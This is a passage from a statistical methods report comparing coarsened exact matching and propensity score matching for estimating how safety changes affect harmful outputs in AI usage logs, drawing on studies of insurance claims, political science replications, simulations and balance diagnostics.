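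Wan ran simulations with seven covariates and 5,000 people. Under Sturges' rule, coarsened exact matching used 14 bins per covariate, which makes more than 100 million strata, and the estimates were often extreme. Dividing each covariate into three groups instead kept enough people to give stable results. Coarsened exact matching then did slightly better than propensity score matching when the regression run after matching had the right form, and worse when it did not.

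### Matching on the covariates without bins

An alternative is to drop the bins and pair each treated conversation with the control closest to it on all the covariates together. This always produces a match, but the match gets worse as covariates are added. Abadie and Imbens (2006) worked out how much worse in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*.

With N controls and k continuous covariates, the distance to the nearest control is of order N^(−1/k). If each covariate is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and there are 100,000 controls, the distance is roughly 0.00001 with one covariate, 0.003 with two, 0.1 with five and 0.3 with ten. With ten covariates, the nearest control is therefore almost a third of a covariate's full range away.

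If the risk of harm changes smoothly with the covariates, the bias from these imperfect matches is also at most of order N^(−1/k). Random error shrinks as N^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. With ten covariates, halving the limit on the bias takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data. Abadie and Imbens show that the bias is negligible in large samples with only one continuous covariate. With more than four, the bias generally shrinks more slowly than the random error. The estimate still approaches the true effect as the log grows, but the confidence interval shrinks faster than the bias, so in a large enough log the interval will usually miss the true effect.

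Two things limit this problem in usage logs. First, covariates with a few fixed values, such as language or account type, do not count toward k in large samples because the analyst can match on them exactly, though they still multiply the strata. Second, a large pool of controls helps when the analyst wants only the effect on the treated. If the number of controls grows as the number of treated conversations raised to the power r, the bias is negligible when r is greater than k/2. With four continuous covariates, the controls must therefore grow faster than the square of the treated group. As a rough guide, 1,000 treated conversations would need more than a million controls, which a large developer may well have. With six continuous covariates, they would need more than a billion.

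The same limit applies to coarsened exact matching. If the analyst narrows the bins as the log's size N grows, while keeping the average number of controls per stratum constant, the bin width can shrink only in proportion to N^(−1/k), where k is the number of covariates.

*Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2011) proposes using regression to remove the remaining bias, which restores the usual N^(−1/2) rate. But this requires a model of harm, which is hard to fit when harm is rare. Another option is to match on the propensity score, which replaces the k covariates with a single number. Matches can then be close no matter how many covariates went into the score, provided the analyst has estimated it well.

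### What propensity matching gives up in precision

Conversations with equal propensity scores can still differ in their covariates by chance, which makes the estimate noisier. Exact matching on the covariates would remove that noise, so propensity score matching is typically less precise for the same number of pairs, as Wan points out in *Propensity Score Matching* (2024).

Wan gives a formula for the trade-off. Let n be the number of pairs from exact matching on the propensity score and m the number from exact matching on the covariates themselves. Then

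relative efficiency = [σ_ε² / (σ_ν² + σ_ε²)] × (n / m)

where σ_ε² is the variance in the outcome that the covariates cannot explain, and σ_ν² is the variance due to covariate differences that matching on the score leaves in place. A value above 1 means that propensity matching is more precise. If the two variances are equal, the first factor is one half, so propensity matching needs twice as many pairs to be as precise.

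The size of σ_ν² depends on whether the covariates influence treatment and outcome in the same proportions:

σ_ν² = sin²(θ) × (variance in the outcome due to the covariates)

Here θ is the angle between the list of coefficients that predict treatment and the list that predict the outcome. If the lists are proportional, θ is zero, conversations with equal scores have equal risk, and propensity matching loses no precision. *Tuning-parameter-free optimal propensity score matching approach for causal inference* (2022) similarly reports that score matching can reach the best possible precision when treatment and outcome depend on the covariates in the same direction. A router that assigns the safety change by predicted harm should come fairly close to this case, but an opt-in setting probably won't.

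For rare harms, the loss of precision hardly matters in either case. Wan's formula assumes a continuous outcome and a linear model, but the same reasoning gives a rough answer for harmful outputs. Suppose a tenth of conversations have a 1% risk of harm and the rest have none, so the overall rate is 0.1%. The variance in risk between conversations is 0.000009, while the variance from chance, given the risk, is about 0.00099. Even if the score captured none of the differences in risk, propensity matching would need only about 1% more pairs, because nearly all the variance comes from chance, which closer matching can't reduce.

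Precision then depends on the number of pairs. In the calculation above, coarsened exact matching with three bins on each of twelve covariates kept 17% of the treated conversations. If propensity matching kept 60%, it would have about 3.5 times as many pairs, and it would be more precise even in the case where it needs twice as many pairs to match the precision of coarsened exact matching. With four or five covariates and a large log, both methods might keep nearly all treated conversations, and precision would give little reason to prefer either.

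### How overlap shrinks

Propensity matching also becomes harder with many covariates. Suppose there are p independent, normally distributed covariates, and the treated mean is 0.3 standard deviations above the control mean on each. The two groups would look much alike on any single covariate. But the propensity score combines the evidence from all of them, so the gap between the groups' scores grows with the square root of p.

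A common measure of this separation is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen treated conversation has a higher score than a randomly chosen control. It is 0.5 if the score can't tell the groups apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Here it equals Φ(0.3 × √(p/2)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For groups of equal size, the table also gives the largest share of treated conversations that can each be paired with their own control with the same score, and the share of all conversations with a score between 0.1 and 0.9.

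| Covariates | AUC | Treated with their own equal-score control | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 64% | 96% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 29% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 13% | 21% |

This decline is much gentler than that of coarsened exact matching, where three bins on each of fifty covariates would make more than 10^23 strata, but it is still serious. The analyst can match more of the treated conversations by reusing controls, but at a score of 0.99 there is only one control for every 99 treated conversations, so each of those controls gets a very large weight.

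D'Amour and colleagues show that the problem is general. They study strict overlap, a stronger version of the overlap condition that requires every propensity score to be at least a fixed distance η from 0 and 1. Flexible estimators need strict overlap for their usual guarantees because the variance of the estimated average effect contains terms divided by the score and by one minus the score.

Strict overlap sounds like a condition on individual conversations, but it limits how much the two groups can differ overall. For groups of equal size and uncorrelated covariates with a standard deviation of 1, the result is

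average gap in means ≤ √(1 / [η(1 − η)] − 4) / √p

If all scores must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the numerator is about 2.7. The average gap can then be at most 0.84 standard deviations with 10 covariates, 0.27 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000. The scores therefore cannot all stay in that range if there are 100 covariates with gaps of 0.3 standard deviations each. Collecting more conversations does not relax this limit, because it applies to the population from which the log is drawn.

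A related result of theirs is even tighter here. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information the covariates carry about which group a conversation belongs to. Strict overlap sets a fixed total for this information, about 1.76 units when η is 0.1, however many covariates there are. Each covariate in the example uses 0.045 units, so the total runs out after 39 of them. (With exactly normal covariates, any gap at all breaks strict overlap, since extreme values give scores arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The limits are more informative about covariates with a bounded range.)

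Estimating only the effect on the treated helps little. It removes the lower limit on the propensity score, but with 100 covariates, keeping only the upper limit of 0.9 in the formula raises the maximum average gap from 0.27 to 0.28.

Adding covariates may not reduce overlap much in two cases that matter for usage logs. The first is when the covariates are strongly correlated, since a hundred of them may then separate the groups no better than five would. The second is when the assignment depends on only a few covariates. If a router reads five signals and assigns the safety change at random given those five, overlap on the five guarantees overlap on everything else in the log, and the analyst doesn't need to match on the rest to remove confounding. D'Amour and colleagues warn that this requires another assumption, that those few signals account for all the confounding. A developer can check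 this against the router's code, while most medical researchers can't check a doctor's decisions in the same way.

### What trimming does to the question

Analysts often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping conversations with extreme scores, such as those below 0.1 or above 0.9. D'Amour and colleagues point out that trimming, like dropping unmatched conversations, changes which effect the analyst is estimating, unless the effect is the same for everyone. In the example with three levels of risk, trimming at 0.9 would remove all the very high-risk prompts, which had a score of 0.92, and leave the same local effect of 2.25 points.

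With many covariates, trimming may also leave very little. D'Amour and colleagues prove that

share kept ≤ (error rate of the best possible classifier) / η

where the classifier guesses from the covariates whether each conversation was treated. If it can guess correctly 99% of the time, then no more than 10% of conversations can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The analyst can estimate this before matching by fitting a classifier to part of the log and testing it on the rest. An accuracy of 99% on the held-out part would already show that trimming to that range must discard at least nine tenths of the conversations.

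D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for methods that change the covariates instead of the sample. These methods would remove information about who was treated but keep what is needed to prevent confounding. The simplest is to leave some covariates out.

### Which covariates are not worth adding

The best covariates to drop are those that predict treatment but have no other connection to harm. Many logs contain some, such as the server that handled the request or the random number that decided when a user's app updated. Matching on them reduces overlap without removing any confounding. *Variable selection when estimating effects in external target populations* simulated a related problem, reweighting the results from one population to fit another. Adjusting for a variable that differed between the populations but had no bearing on the size of the effect raised the standard error by about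 80%.

Such covariates can also increase bias if any confounding is unmeasured. Suppose a safety setting is on by default in one version of an app and off by default in another, and each user gets a version at random. Users can change the setting, and those in crisis are more likely to want it on, but the log doesn't record who is in crisis. Suppose also that the setting has no effect on harm.

| Default | Users | Conversations | Share with setting on | Harm rate |
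|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Not in crisis | 5,000 | 10% | 1% |
| Off | In crisis | 5,000 | 30% | 5% |
| On | Not in crisis | 5,000 | 70% | 1% |
| On | In crisis | 5,000 | 90% | 5% |

If the analyst ignores the default, 60% of the treated conversations and 40% of the controls come from users in crisis. The harm rates are 3.4% and 2.6%, so the setting appears to raise harm by 0.8 percentage points. If the analyst matches on the default, the apparent rise is 1.25 points among users of either version, so adding this covariate increases the bias by more than half.

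This happens because the default was a source of random variation in who got the setting. Among users with the same default, that variation is gone, and being in crisis explains more of the remaining difference between treated and control conversations. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) proves that the bias increases in this way under fairly broad conditions. In the simplest version, the covariate and the hidden confounder both make treatment more likely, without interacting, and the confounder also makes the outcome more likely. The paper also shows cases in which the bias does not grow. With no unmeasured confounding, there is no bias to amplify, so matching on the covariate only reduces precision.

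A variable like the default, which affects the outcome only through the treatment, is an instrumental variable. It is more useful outside the matching than in it, because the analyst can compare everyone whose default was on with everyone whose default was off. Both groups have a harm rate of 3%, which correctly shows that the setting has no effect.

Covariates that strongly predict treatment but weakly predict harm are harder cases. They are confounders, so omitting them causes some bias, but including them can amplify the bias from confounders that the log lacks. In one example in *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adding such a covariate made the bias about 65% larger, even though it blocked a source of confounding. This is a reason not to choose covariates by how well they predict treatment. Older guidance encouraged doing so. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger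 Effect Estimates* (2012) cites a 2007 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that advised investigators to include predictors of treatment whether or not they predicted the outcome.

A covariate can also create bias where none existed. Suppose people visit a help page about safety settings for one of two reasons. Some like adjusting settings, which makes them likely to opt in. Others have had a disturbing exchange, which makes later harm more likely. If the two factors are unrelated, neither confounds the comparison. But visitors who don't care about settings must mostly have come because of a disturbing exchange, so matching on page visits links treatment to risk among visitors. Ding and colleagues describe this problem, known as M-bias, as a separate exception to the common advice to adjust for everything recorded before treatment.

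The analyst should look for covariates that predict harm. If the two groups hardly differ on such a covariate, adding it to a propensity score reduces overlap very little and evens out chance differences. In coarsened exact matching, adding a covariate with three bins can triple the number of strata, so only a strong confounder is worth adding. When the analyst can't tell whether a strong predictor of treatment also affects harm, including it is usually safer, because omitting a confounder as important as prompt risk can reverse the sign of the estimate. The analyst can then repeat the match without that covariate and report both results.

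## What studies comparing the two methods found

Each added covariate multiplies the number of strata, so coarsened exact matching (CEM) should eventually run out of matches, while propensity score matching (PSM) should keep finding them for longer. Researchers have compared the two methods on insurance claims, political science data and simulated data, and the results mostly fit this prediction. None of these comparisons used logs from an AI model. In some of them the true effect was also unknown, which makes it harder to say which method was right.

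### Insurance claims with up to 119 covariates

The comparison with the most covariates comes from research on drug safety. In *Evaluating the utility of coarsened exact matching for pharmacoepidemiology*, Ripollone, Huybrechts and colleagues (2020) tested both methods on US insurance claims. Ripollone's doctoral dissertation, *Exploration of structural and statistical biases* (2019), gives the detailed results. Like usage logs, claims data are collected for purposes other than research and contain far more possible covariates than anyone could match on exactly.

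The main data set covered 49,653 people aged 65 or over who had started taking a painkiller. About a third, the treated group, took an older type (non-selective NSAIDs), and the rest took a newer type (selective COX-2 inhibitors). The outcome was a gastrointestinal complication, which 552 people had. Ripollone first matched on 19 covariates chosen for their clinical importance, then added 50 or 100 more that an algorithm picked from the medical records. CEM used the software's default bins. PSM formed one-to-one pairs with a caliper of 0.025 on the propensity score itself.

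Ripollone also tried fine stratification, which sorts people into 50 strata by propensity score and weights the comparison group in each stratum as CEM does. It amounts to CEM with the propensity score as the only covariate.

| Covariates | Method | People kept | Complications kept | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | CEM | 16,139 | 106 | 1.68 | 1.09 to 2.58 | 2.36 |
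| 19 | PSM | 34,150 | 355 | 1.05 | 0.86 to 1.29 | 1.51 |
| 19 | Fine stratification | 49,634 | 552 | 1.08 | 0.90 to 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 69 | CEM | 3,226 | 10 | 2.55 | 0.64 to 10.09 | 15.73 |
| 69 | PSM | 33,368 | 339 | 1.12 | 0.90 to 1.38 | 1.53 |
| 69 | Fine stratification | 49,626 | 552 | 1.12 | 0.93 to 1.36 | 1.47 |
| 119 | CEM | 1,763 | 6 | 1.71 | 0.31 to 9.48 | 30.58 |
| 119 | PSM | 33,174 | 340 | 1.09 | 0.88 to 1.34 | 1.53 |
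| 119 | Fine stratification | 49,626 | 552 | 1.12 | 0.92 to 1.37 | 1.48 |

CEM gave the best balance with every set of covariates, but even with 19 covariates it lost about 70% of the people and 80% of the complications. With 119 covariates, only six complications remained. PSM had almost no further losses when the number of covariates rose from 19 to 119.

CEM dropped people who had complications at a higher rate than people who did not. In the full data, 1.1% of people had a complication, compared with 0.7% of those CEM matched on 19 covariates and 0.3% of those it matched on 69. People with more illnesses and prescriptions probably have more unusual combinations of covariates, which makes them harder to match exactly. In usage logs, CEM would probably drop risky conversations at a higher rate for the same reason.

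The table doesn't show which estimate was closest to the truth. Drug companies developed COX-2 inhibitors to be easier on the stomach, so the older painkillers may well have caused more complications, and an estimate of 1.68 isn't implausible. Ripollone therefore also ran simulations with a known answer, keeping people's real covariates and painkillers but generating new complications from a model in which the choice of painkiller made no difference. Each scenario had 1,000 simulated cohorts of 25,000 people, with a complication rate of 20% and between 5% and 40% of people treated.

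CEM had the largest overall error in every scenario. The table shows one scenario, with 19 covariates and 20% of people treated, in which the effect of age on complications depended on how ill the person was. The estimates are log risk ratios, and the true value is zero.

| Method | Average error (bias) | Variance | Overall error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | −0.103 | not given | not given |
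| CEM | 0.327 | 0.226 | 0.577 |
| PSM | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| Fine stratification | 0.070 | 0.027 | 0.178 |

An average error of 0.327 would make a drug choice with no effect appear to increase risk by 39%. CEM removed 97% of the measured imbalance, but the average error of its estimates was three times that of estimates from the unmatched data.

Ripollone attributes this to sparse data. Ratio estimates are biased when counts are small. Suppose each group should have 10 complications. If chance lowers the control group's count to 5, the risk ratio doubles, but if chance raises it to 15, the ratio falls by only a third. These errors don't cancel, even on a logarithmic scale. A difference in rates doesn't have this asymmetry, so a developer who measures the fall in harm in percentage points would avoid much of this bias, though the estimate would still have high variance.

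PSM did almost as well as fine stratification, except when few people were treated. This is good evidence for score-based methods, because the simulations kept people's real choices of painkiller, and nobody knew the correct model for those choices. But the simulated complications depended only on covariates the analyst had, so there was no unmeasured confounding.

A second data set more closely resembles a safety change that reaches a tiny share of traffic. It covered 886,996 pregnancies, and the woman took a statin during the first three months in 1,152 of them. The outcome was a malformation in the infant. With 20 covariates, the upper limit of the interval was 4.35 times the lower limit for CEM, 1.88 times for PSM and 1.60 times for fine stratification. CEM had the widest interval even though it kept 11,321 pregnancies and PSM kept only 2,302. PSM matched all but one of the statin users,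 whereas CEM presumably kept many controls for a small number of them.

PSM left noticeably worse balance than CEM here, perhaps partly because of the caliper. Only 0.13% of pregnancies involved the drug, so most scores were close to zero, and a caliper of 0.025 on the score ruled out very few matches. A caliper on the logit would have been stricter for those low scores.

Ripollone and colleagues conclude that CEM might not be the best choice for large claims databases with many covariates, but might be ideal when there are fewer than ten strong confounders. That is a sensible guide, but the dissertation's smallest set had 19 covariates, so its results don't show where the limit is. The results also come mainly from default settings, though CEM's error was still large in the scenario in the table above, where Ripollone set the bins for age and illness by hand.

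### Replications of political science papers

Black, Lalkiya and Lerner (2022), in *The Trouble with Coarsened Exact Matching*, are more critical of CEM and advise researchers never to use it as their only method. They reanalysed four papers from the *American Journal of Political Science* that had used it. Their paper is an unfinished working draft from June 2022. It contains provisional standard errors and notes such as "more to come here", and its abstract refers to five replications instead of four.

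One paper compared CEM, with its default bins, to PSM, nearest-neighbor matching on the covariates, and three methods that reweight the controls without forming pairs. Each method was followed by a regression. CEM kept 61% of the treated units in a study of campaign advertising but only 5% in a study of partisanship by Mason (2015), which matched on ten covariates. The other methods kept every treated unit.

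PSM kept every treated unit because Black and colleagues set no caliper, which is not in itself an advantage. Without a caliper, PSM had to pair each treated unit with its nearest control, however different the two were. A fairer test would have given PSM a caliper and then counted the treated units it dropped.

CEM was also much less precise. For each method, Black and colleagues divided the standard error by the average for the other five methods. The mean ratio was 2.22 for CEM and 0.78 for PSM. (The figure for PSM is below 1 partly because the average it is compared with includes CEM's large standard errors.)

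#### The judges study

The most detailed replication concerns a 2016 study by Black and Owens (a different Black). They examined whether US appeals court judges who were contenders for the Supreme Court decide cases differently while the Court has a vacancy. Of 11,787 decisions, 4,901 came during a vacancy and count as treated. Matching on seven covariates, CEM kept 1,803 of them. The table gives the estimated effects as changes in the log odds, where zero means no effect.

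| Outcome | CEM | PSM | Other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge writes a dissent | 0.907 | −0.167 | −0.062 to −0.042 |
| Judge writes a pro-US decision | 1.161 | 0.679 | 0.574 to 0.652 |
| Decision fits the president's ideology | 0.350 | 0.283 | 0.126 to 0.140 |

CEM estimates that a vacancy multiplies the odds of a dissent by about 2.5, while every other method estimates a slight fall that is not statistically significant. Black and colleagues accept that they don't know the true effects, but they treat the average of the other methods as a fair approximation. CEM's estimate for dissents is 5.19 standard errors from that average.

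That standard has several problems. The other methods all use the same covariates, and several rely on similar models of who was treated, so they can agree because they share a mistake. They also estimate the effect on all 4,901 treated decisions, whereas CEM estimates it only for the 1,803 it matched. If the effect varies between decisions, CEM's estimate can differ from the others without either being wrong. The other methods also don't always agree with one another. For the president's ideology, PSM's estimate is closer to CEM's than to the rest.

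The figure of 5.19 is also misleading because it is measured in the other methods' standard errors, which are much smaller than CEM's. The gap is about 2.2 when measured in CEM's own largest standard error, 0.451. Across all the outcomes examined, CEM's estimates differed from the other methods' mean by an average of 3.34 of those methods' standard errors. An unbiased method as imprecise as CEM would differ by an average of roughly 1.8, so noise explains a good part of the discrepancy but probably not all of it.

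A better test compares CEM's result with estimates from parts of the same data. Black and colleagues divided the decisions into ten groups by propensity score and estimated the effect on dissents within each. The weighted average was 0.027, and CEM's estimate of 0.907 was higher than the estimate in any group. An overall odds ratio isn't simply the average of the ratios within groups, but, as Wan notes, it is generally closer to no effect than they are. CEM's estimate was further from no effect, which makes it hard to believe.

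However, in the same test, the average across the ten groups for pro-US decisions was 0.236, far below CEM's 1.161 but also well below the other methods' average of 0.621. Either the test is unreliable for that outcome or all the methods overstate the effect.

#### Adding covariates and adding noise

Black and colleagues then varied the number of covariates used for matching while keeping all seven in the regression that followed. They repeated the analysis for many randomly chosen combinations of covariates. With one to three covariates, CEM's estimates for dissents looked unremarkable, but each additional covariate moved them further from the other methods' estimates. For pro-US decisions, CEM's estimate looked normal with up to five covariates, then jumped at the sixth and rose again at the seventh.

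They also added covariates made of random numbers, unrelated to the vacancies or the decisions. These can't confound the estimate, so a good method should give nearly the same result with or without them. Over 1,000 repetitions, adding one continuous random covariate raised CEM's estimate for dissents by 0.58 on average. Adding a two-valued random covariate as well raised it by 1.53. The largest average change for PSM was 0.05.

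Some of CEM's estimates rose by more than 16, which would mean multiplying the odds of a dissent by several million. Logistic regression typically gives such numbers when almost no outcomes remain in one of the groups. In a study of rare harms, a useless covariate can likewise leave the matched sample with too few harmful outputs for the regression to work. The analyst may then conclude that the covariate was important because adding it changed the estimate so much.

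In another test, Black and colleagues kept the real covariates and vacancies but replaced the outcome with random numbers. CEM produced a statistically significant effect about 45% of the time instead of the intended 5%. PSM stayed near 5%, and the weighting methods reached about 15%. Because the outcome was random, matching could not have biased the estimates, so CEM's standard errors must have been too small. Better standard errors might fix this problem, but they would not recover the lost matches.

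A developer can run this test on its own matched log by repeatedly replacing the harm labels with random ones at the same overall rate. If far more than 5% of the repetitions show a significant effect, the standard errors are wrong. The random labels should be correlated within each user to reflect repeat users.

The draft also reports that the original CEM software handled two-valued and categorical covariates incorrectly and so lost matches. According to Black and colleagues, the version in the MatchIt package corrects this fault. Ripollone used the original package with mostly two-valued covariates, so the fault may have increased the losses in the claims data.

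### Simulations with two, five and seven covariates

*Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, Wan's January 2026 preprint, uses simulations, so the true effect is known. Most of the simulations had samples of 5,000 people, about 30% of them treated, and a continuous outcome. Wan tried CEM with automatic bins and with only three groups per covariate, and used the standard caliper for PSM.

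With two covariates, automatic CEM and PSM were nearly equal. The effect in these simulations varied from person to person. Wan estimated the average effect on the treated in two ways, from the plain difference between the matched groups and with a regression. The table shows the average estimates over 2,000 repetitions with about 30% of people treated.

| Analysis after matching | True effect | PSM | CEM, automatic bins | CEM, three groups |
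|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference, simple outcome | 0.858 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 1.330 |
| Regression of the right form | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Plain difference, curved outcome | 1.484 | 1.281 | 1.266 | 0.720 |
| Regression of the wrong form | 1.484 | 1.479 | 1.448 | 0.730 |

When the matching was close, the estimates were accurate even if the regression had the wrong form. PSM was then off by less than 1% and automatic CEM by about 2%. Coarse bins gave accurate estimates only when the regression had the right form. With the wrong form, CEM with three groups gave an estimate of only half the true effect, and the regression barely improved on the plain difference.

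The plain differences are inaccurate even for PSM because they leave out treated people who had no match, while the regression estimates cover all treated people. When only about 10% of people were treated and the outcome was simple, PSM found more matches, and its plain difference was within 2% of the true effect.

The five-covariate simulations, in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, gave a similar ranking. Without regression, PSM had the least bias and three-group CEM the most. With a regression of the right form, PSM and automatic CEM both had little bias. PSM did slightly better, possibly because it kept more people. With the wrong form, the difference between them was larger, but both still did much better than the same regression on unmatched data.

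With seven covariates, CEM with automatic bins often gave extreme estimates. Three-group CEM did slightly better than PSM if the regression had the right form, because it kept more people. This was the only case where CEM clearly did better, and it is a weak reason to choose three-group CEM because an analyst can't know in advance whether the regression has the right form.

Wan's simulations favor PSM because the score model was correct by design. They also disadvantage CEM because the covariates were independent. Correlated covariates fill fewer strata, so CEM would probably find more matches in real data with seven covariates.

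PSM performed well under such conditions in Wan's April preprint, which simulated 1,000 data sets of 10,000 people with a true effect of 1.5. Seven regressions on the unmatched data gave average estimates from 0.36 to 5.35. All seven gave an average of 1.499 after PSM and 1.503 after exact matching. There were only two confounders, one with 11 possible values and the other with two. CEM with one bin for each value would have been the same as exact matching, so this result is no reason to prefer PSM.

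### Checks against trials and ordinary regression

*Propensity score matching versus coarsened exact matching in observational comparative effectiveness research* (2021) checked estimates from both methods against randomised trials, which are a better standard than agreement between methods. It used two treatment comparisons from a Canadian database of prostate cancer radiotherapy. Both CEM and PSM improved balance while keeping most of the patients, and the estimates moved closer to the trial results as balance improved.

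This is the most encouraging result for CEM, and it shows that heavy losses are not inevitable on real data. The evidence is still limited because it covers one disease and two comparisons. Trial patients also often differ from patients in ordinary care, so even a perfect method might not reproduce a trial's result exactly. A developer could run a similar check by comparing the estimate from matched logs with the result of a small randomised holdout for one safety change. Agreement between the two would make matching more credible for similar changes that were released to users in the same way.

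Neither matching method always beats ordinary regression. Vable, Kiang and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of Matching Methods as Compared with Unmatched Ordinary Least Squares Regression*, simulated data with different degrees of overlap, shares of people treated and errors in the regression model. Matching often gave more biased results than regression on the whole sample, especially when overlap was poor. With poor overlap and a correct regression model, the false positive rate should have been 5%. It was 4.8% for regression, 1.6% for PSM and 18.2% for CEM. PSM's low rate means its test was too strict and would miss some real effects.

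These simulations favor regression because the effect was the same for everyone. A safety change usually helps more with some prompts than with others, and a simple regression then averages the effects with weights that may not match the treated conversations. The simulations also used the correct regression model, which an analyst of real logs can't count on having.

Vable and colleagues suggest running both matching and regression. In their simulations, regression was unbiased more often than matching when the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped, and less often when they did not. This rule is easy to apply, but it can fail if CEM has lost most of its matches. An interval as wide as the one in the claims data, from 0.31 to 9.48, overlaps with almost any other, so the overlap doesn't show whether the regression is right.

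### How far the results carry over to usage logs

Ripollone, Black and colleagues, and Wan all find that CEM with default bins becomes unreliable as covariates accumulate, but they differ on how many it takes. CEM's estimates began to go wrong at the fourth covariate for dissents and the sixth for pro-US decisions in the judges data, and at seven covariates in Wan's simulations. In the claims data, CEM still kept a third of the people when matching on 19 covariates, because most of those covariates had only two values. The number of covariates is therefore a poor guide to whether CEM will be reliable. It is better to count the treated conversations left after matching, and to have someone who isn't choosing the bins count the harmful outputs.

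The studies provide less evidence about CEM with a few well-chosen covariates and bins set by hand, which is how Iacus and colleagues recommend using it. A developer who knows the three signals and the thresholds a router used is much better placed to use CEM this way than a researcher who gives the software 69 medical codes.

The most obvious difference between these data sets and usage logs is size. The painkiller data had 49,653 people, while a log may have millions of conversations. More data fills more strata, but the default number of bins per covariate also rises, from 17 at that size to 21 for a million conversations. With four continuous covariates, this more than doubles the number of strata. A log of a million conversations is about 20 times larger than the painkiller data, but each stratum holds only about nine times as many observations on average. If the analyst keeps the number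 of bins fixed, the average rises by the full 20 times.

Harmful outputs are much rarer than most of the outcomes in these studies. Ripollone's simulated complications affected 20% of people, and Wan's main simulations used a continuous outcome, which provides information about every person. Suppose a log has a million conversations and 1,000 harmful outputs, and CEM discards the same shares of conversations and harmful outputs as it did of people and outcomes with 19 covariates in the claims data. About 325,000 conversations would remain, but only about 190 harmful outputs. If each group had 95 of those, the analyst could reliably detect a halving of harm but not a 20% fall.

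Fine stratification deserves more attention here than it usually gets, because it kept all 552 complications in the painkiller data. When the control group is large, it can use nearly every control conversation rather than one per treated conversation. But 50 strata may be too few if the risk of harm in a log rises steeply among the highest scores, so the analyst should check for differences within the top strata and split them if necessary.

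The last difference is that usage logs contain free text, while the claims data recorded diagnoses and prescriptions as codes, which an analyst can use directly as covariates. Much of what makes a prompt risky is in its wording, but none of these comparisons tested either method on free text. A single topic label may miss most of that risk, while an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, can add hundreds of covariates.

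## How to check balance, and whether propensity matching makes it worse

Neither matching method guarantees that the treated and control conversations end up alike. The propensity score may come from the wrong model, and conversations in the same wide bin can differ greatly. The analyst can check for these problems by comparing the covariates of the matched groups before looking at any outcomes. If the balance is poor, the usual remedy is to revise the score or the bins and match again. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, reviewed 230 articles that applied PSM to real data and found that only 6% checked balance repeatedly.

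King and Nielsen also argue that PSM often makes balance worse. Other researchers dispute this, and much of the dispute is about how to measure balance.

### Standardised mean differences

The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the gap between the two groups' means on a covariate, divided by the pooled standard deviation:

SMD = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √[(s₁² + s₀²) / 2]

The subscript 1 stands for treated conversations and 0 for controls. For a yes-or-no covariate, the means are the shares p₁ and p₀, and the variances are p₁(1 − p₁) and p₀(1 − p₀). In the constructed example, 80% of treated prompts and 20% of control prompts are high-risk, so the SMD is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Weighting with CEM reduces it to zero.

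*Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) used the SMD to check a matched study of 9,104 heart attack patients in Ontario, a third of whom left the hospital with a prescription for statins. Before matching, the SMD for high blood lipids was 0.910. After PSM it was 0.006, and the largest SMD among the 24 covariates was 0.030.

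Many analysts accept any SMD below 0.1. Austin notes that there is no consensus on this threshold, and that the acceptable imbalance probably depends on how well the covariate predicts the outcome. For a typical continuous covariate, 0.1 is a small difference. When two normal distributions are that far apart, only 7.7% of their combined area does not overlap.

An SMD threshold of 0.1 is far too lenient for rare and dangerous traits. Suppose 0.10% of control conversations and 0.75% of treated ones come from accounts with a past suspension. The trait is 7.5 times as common in the treated group, but the SMD is only 0.10. Suppose also that, without the safety change, 20% of conversations from previously suspended accounts would produce harm, compared with 0.08% of other conversations. The control group's harm rate is then 0.10%, while the treated group's would have been 0.23% without the change.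 If the change halved harm, the treated rate would be 0.115%, and the change would appear to have slightly increased harm.

### Differences that the means hide

Two groups can have the same mean on a covariate even when its distribution differs greatly between them. Suppose half the treated prompts have a risk score of 0.1 and half 0.9, while half the controls have 0.4 and half 0.6. Both means are 0.5, so the SMD is zero. If nearly all harm comes from prompts that score above 0.8, the treated prompts are much more likely to lead to harm.

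The variance ratio, s₁² / s₀², shows this difference. Here it is 0.16 / 0.01 = 16, while a common rule of thumb is between 0.5 and 2. The ratio adds no information for yes-or-no covariates, whose variance depends only on their mean, and it can miss differences in the shape of a distribution. Austin therefore also recommends graphs that compare the whole distributions.

Checking one covariate at a time also misses imbalance in combinations of covariates. In the earlier example with topic and length, the two groups had identical shares of each topic and each length, but long cybersecurity prompts made up 40% of the treated group and 10% of the controls. The SMD for this combination is 0.74, so the analyst would find this imbalance by checking the product of the two covariates.

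Comparing the two groups' estimated propensity scores would not reveal it, because the misspecified model in that example gave every conversation a score of 0.5. Austin calls such comparisons uninformative.

Twenty covariates have 190 pairwise products, and some of these will look imbalanced by chance. If the true difference is zero and there are n conversations in each group, Austin gives the range that should contain 95% of SMDs as

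±1.96 × √(2 / n)

With 1,000 pairs, the range is ±0.088, and about five of the 190 products would exceed 0.1 even if the score model were right. With 100,000 pairs, the range is ±0.009, and an SMD of 0.1 for a product almost certainly reflects a real fault in the matching. The formula assumes a continuous covariate and two independent samples. Matched groups are not independent, so Austin proposes resampling the data to find the range.

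The L1 distance covers all the covariates and their combinations at once. The analyst sorts the conversations into bins on every covariate, as in CEM, and compares the share of each group in each stratum:

L1 = ½ × Σₛ |fₛ − gₛ|

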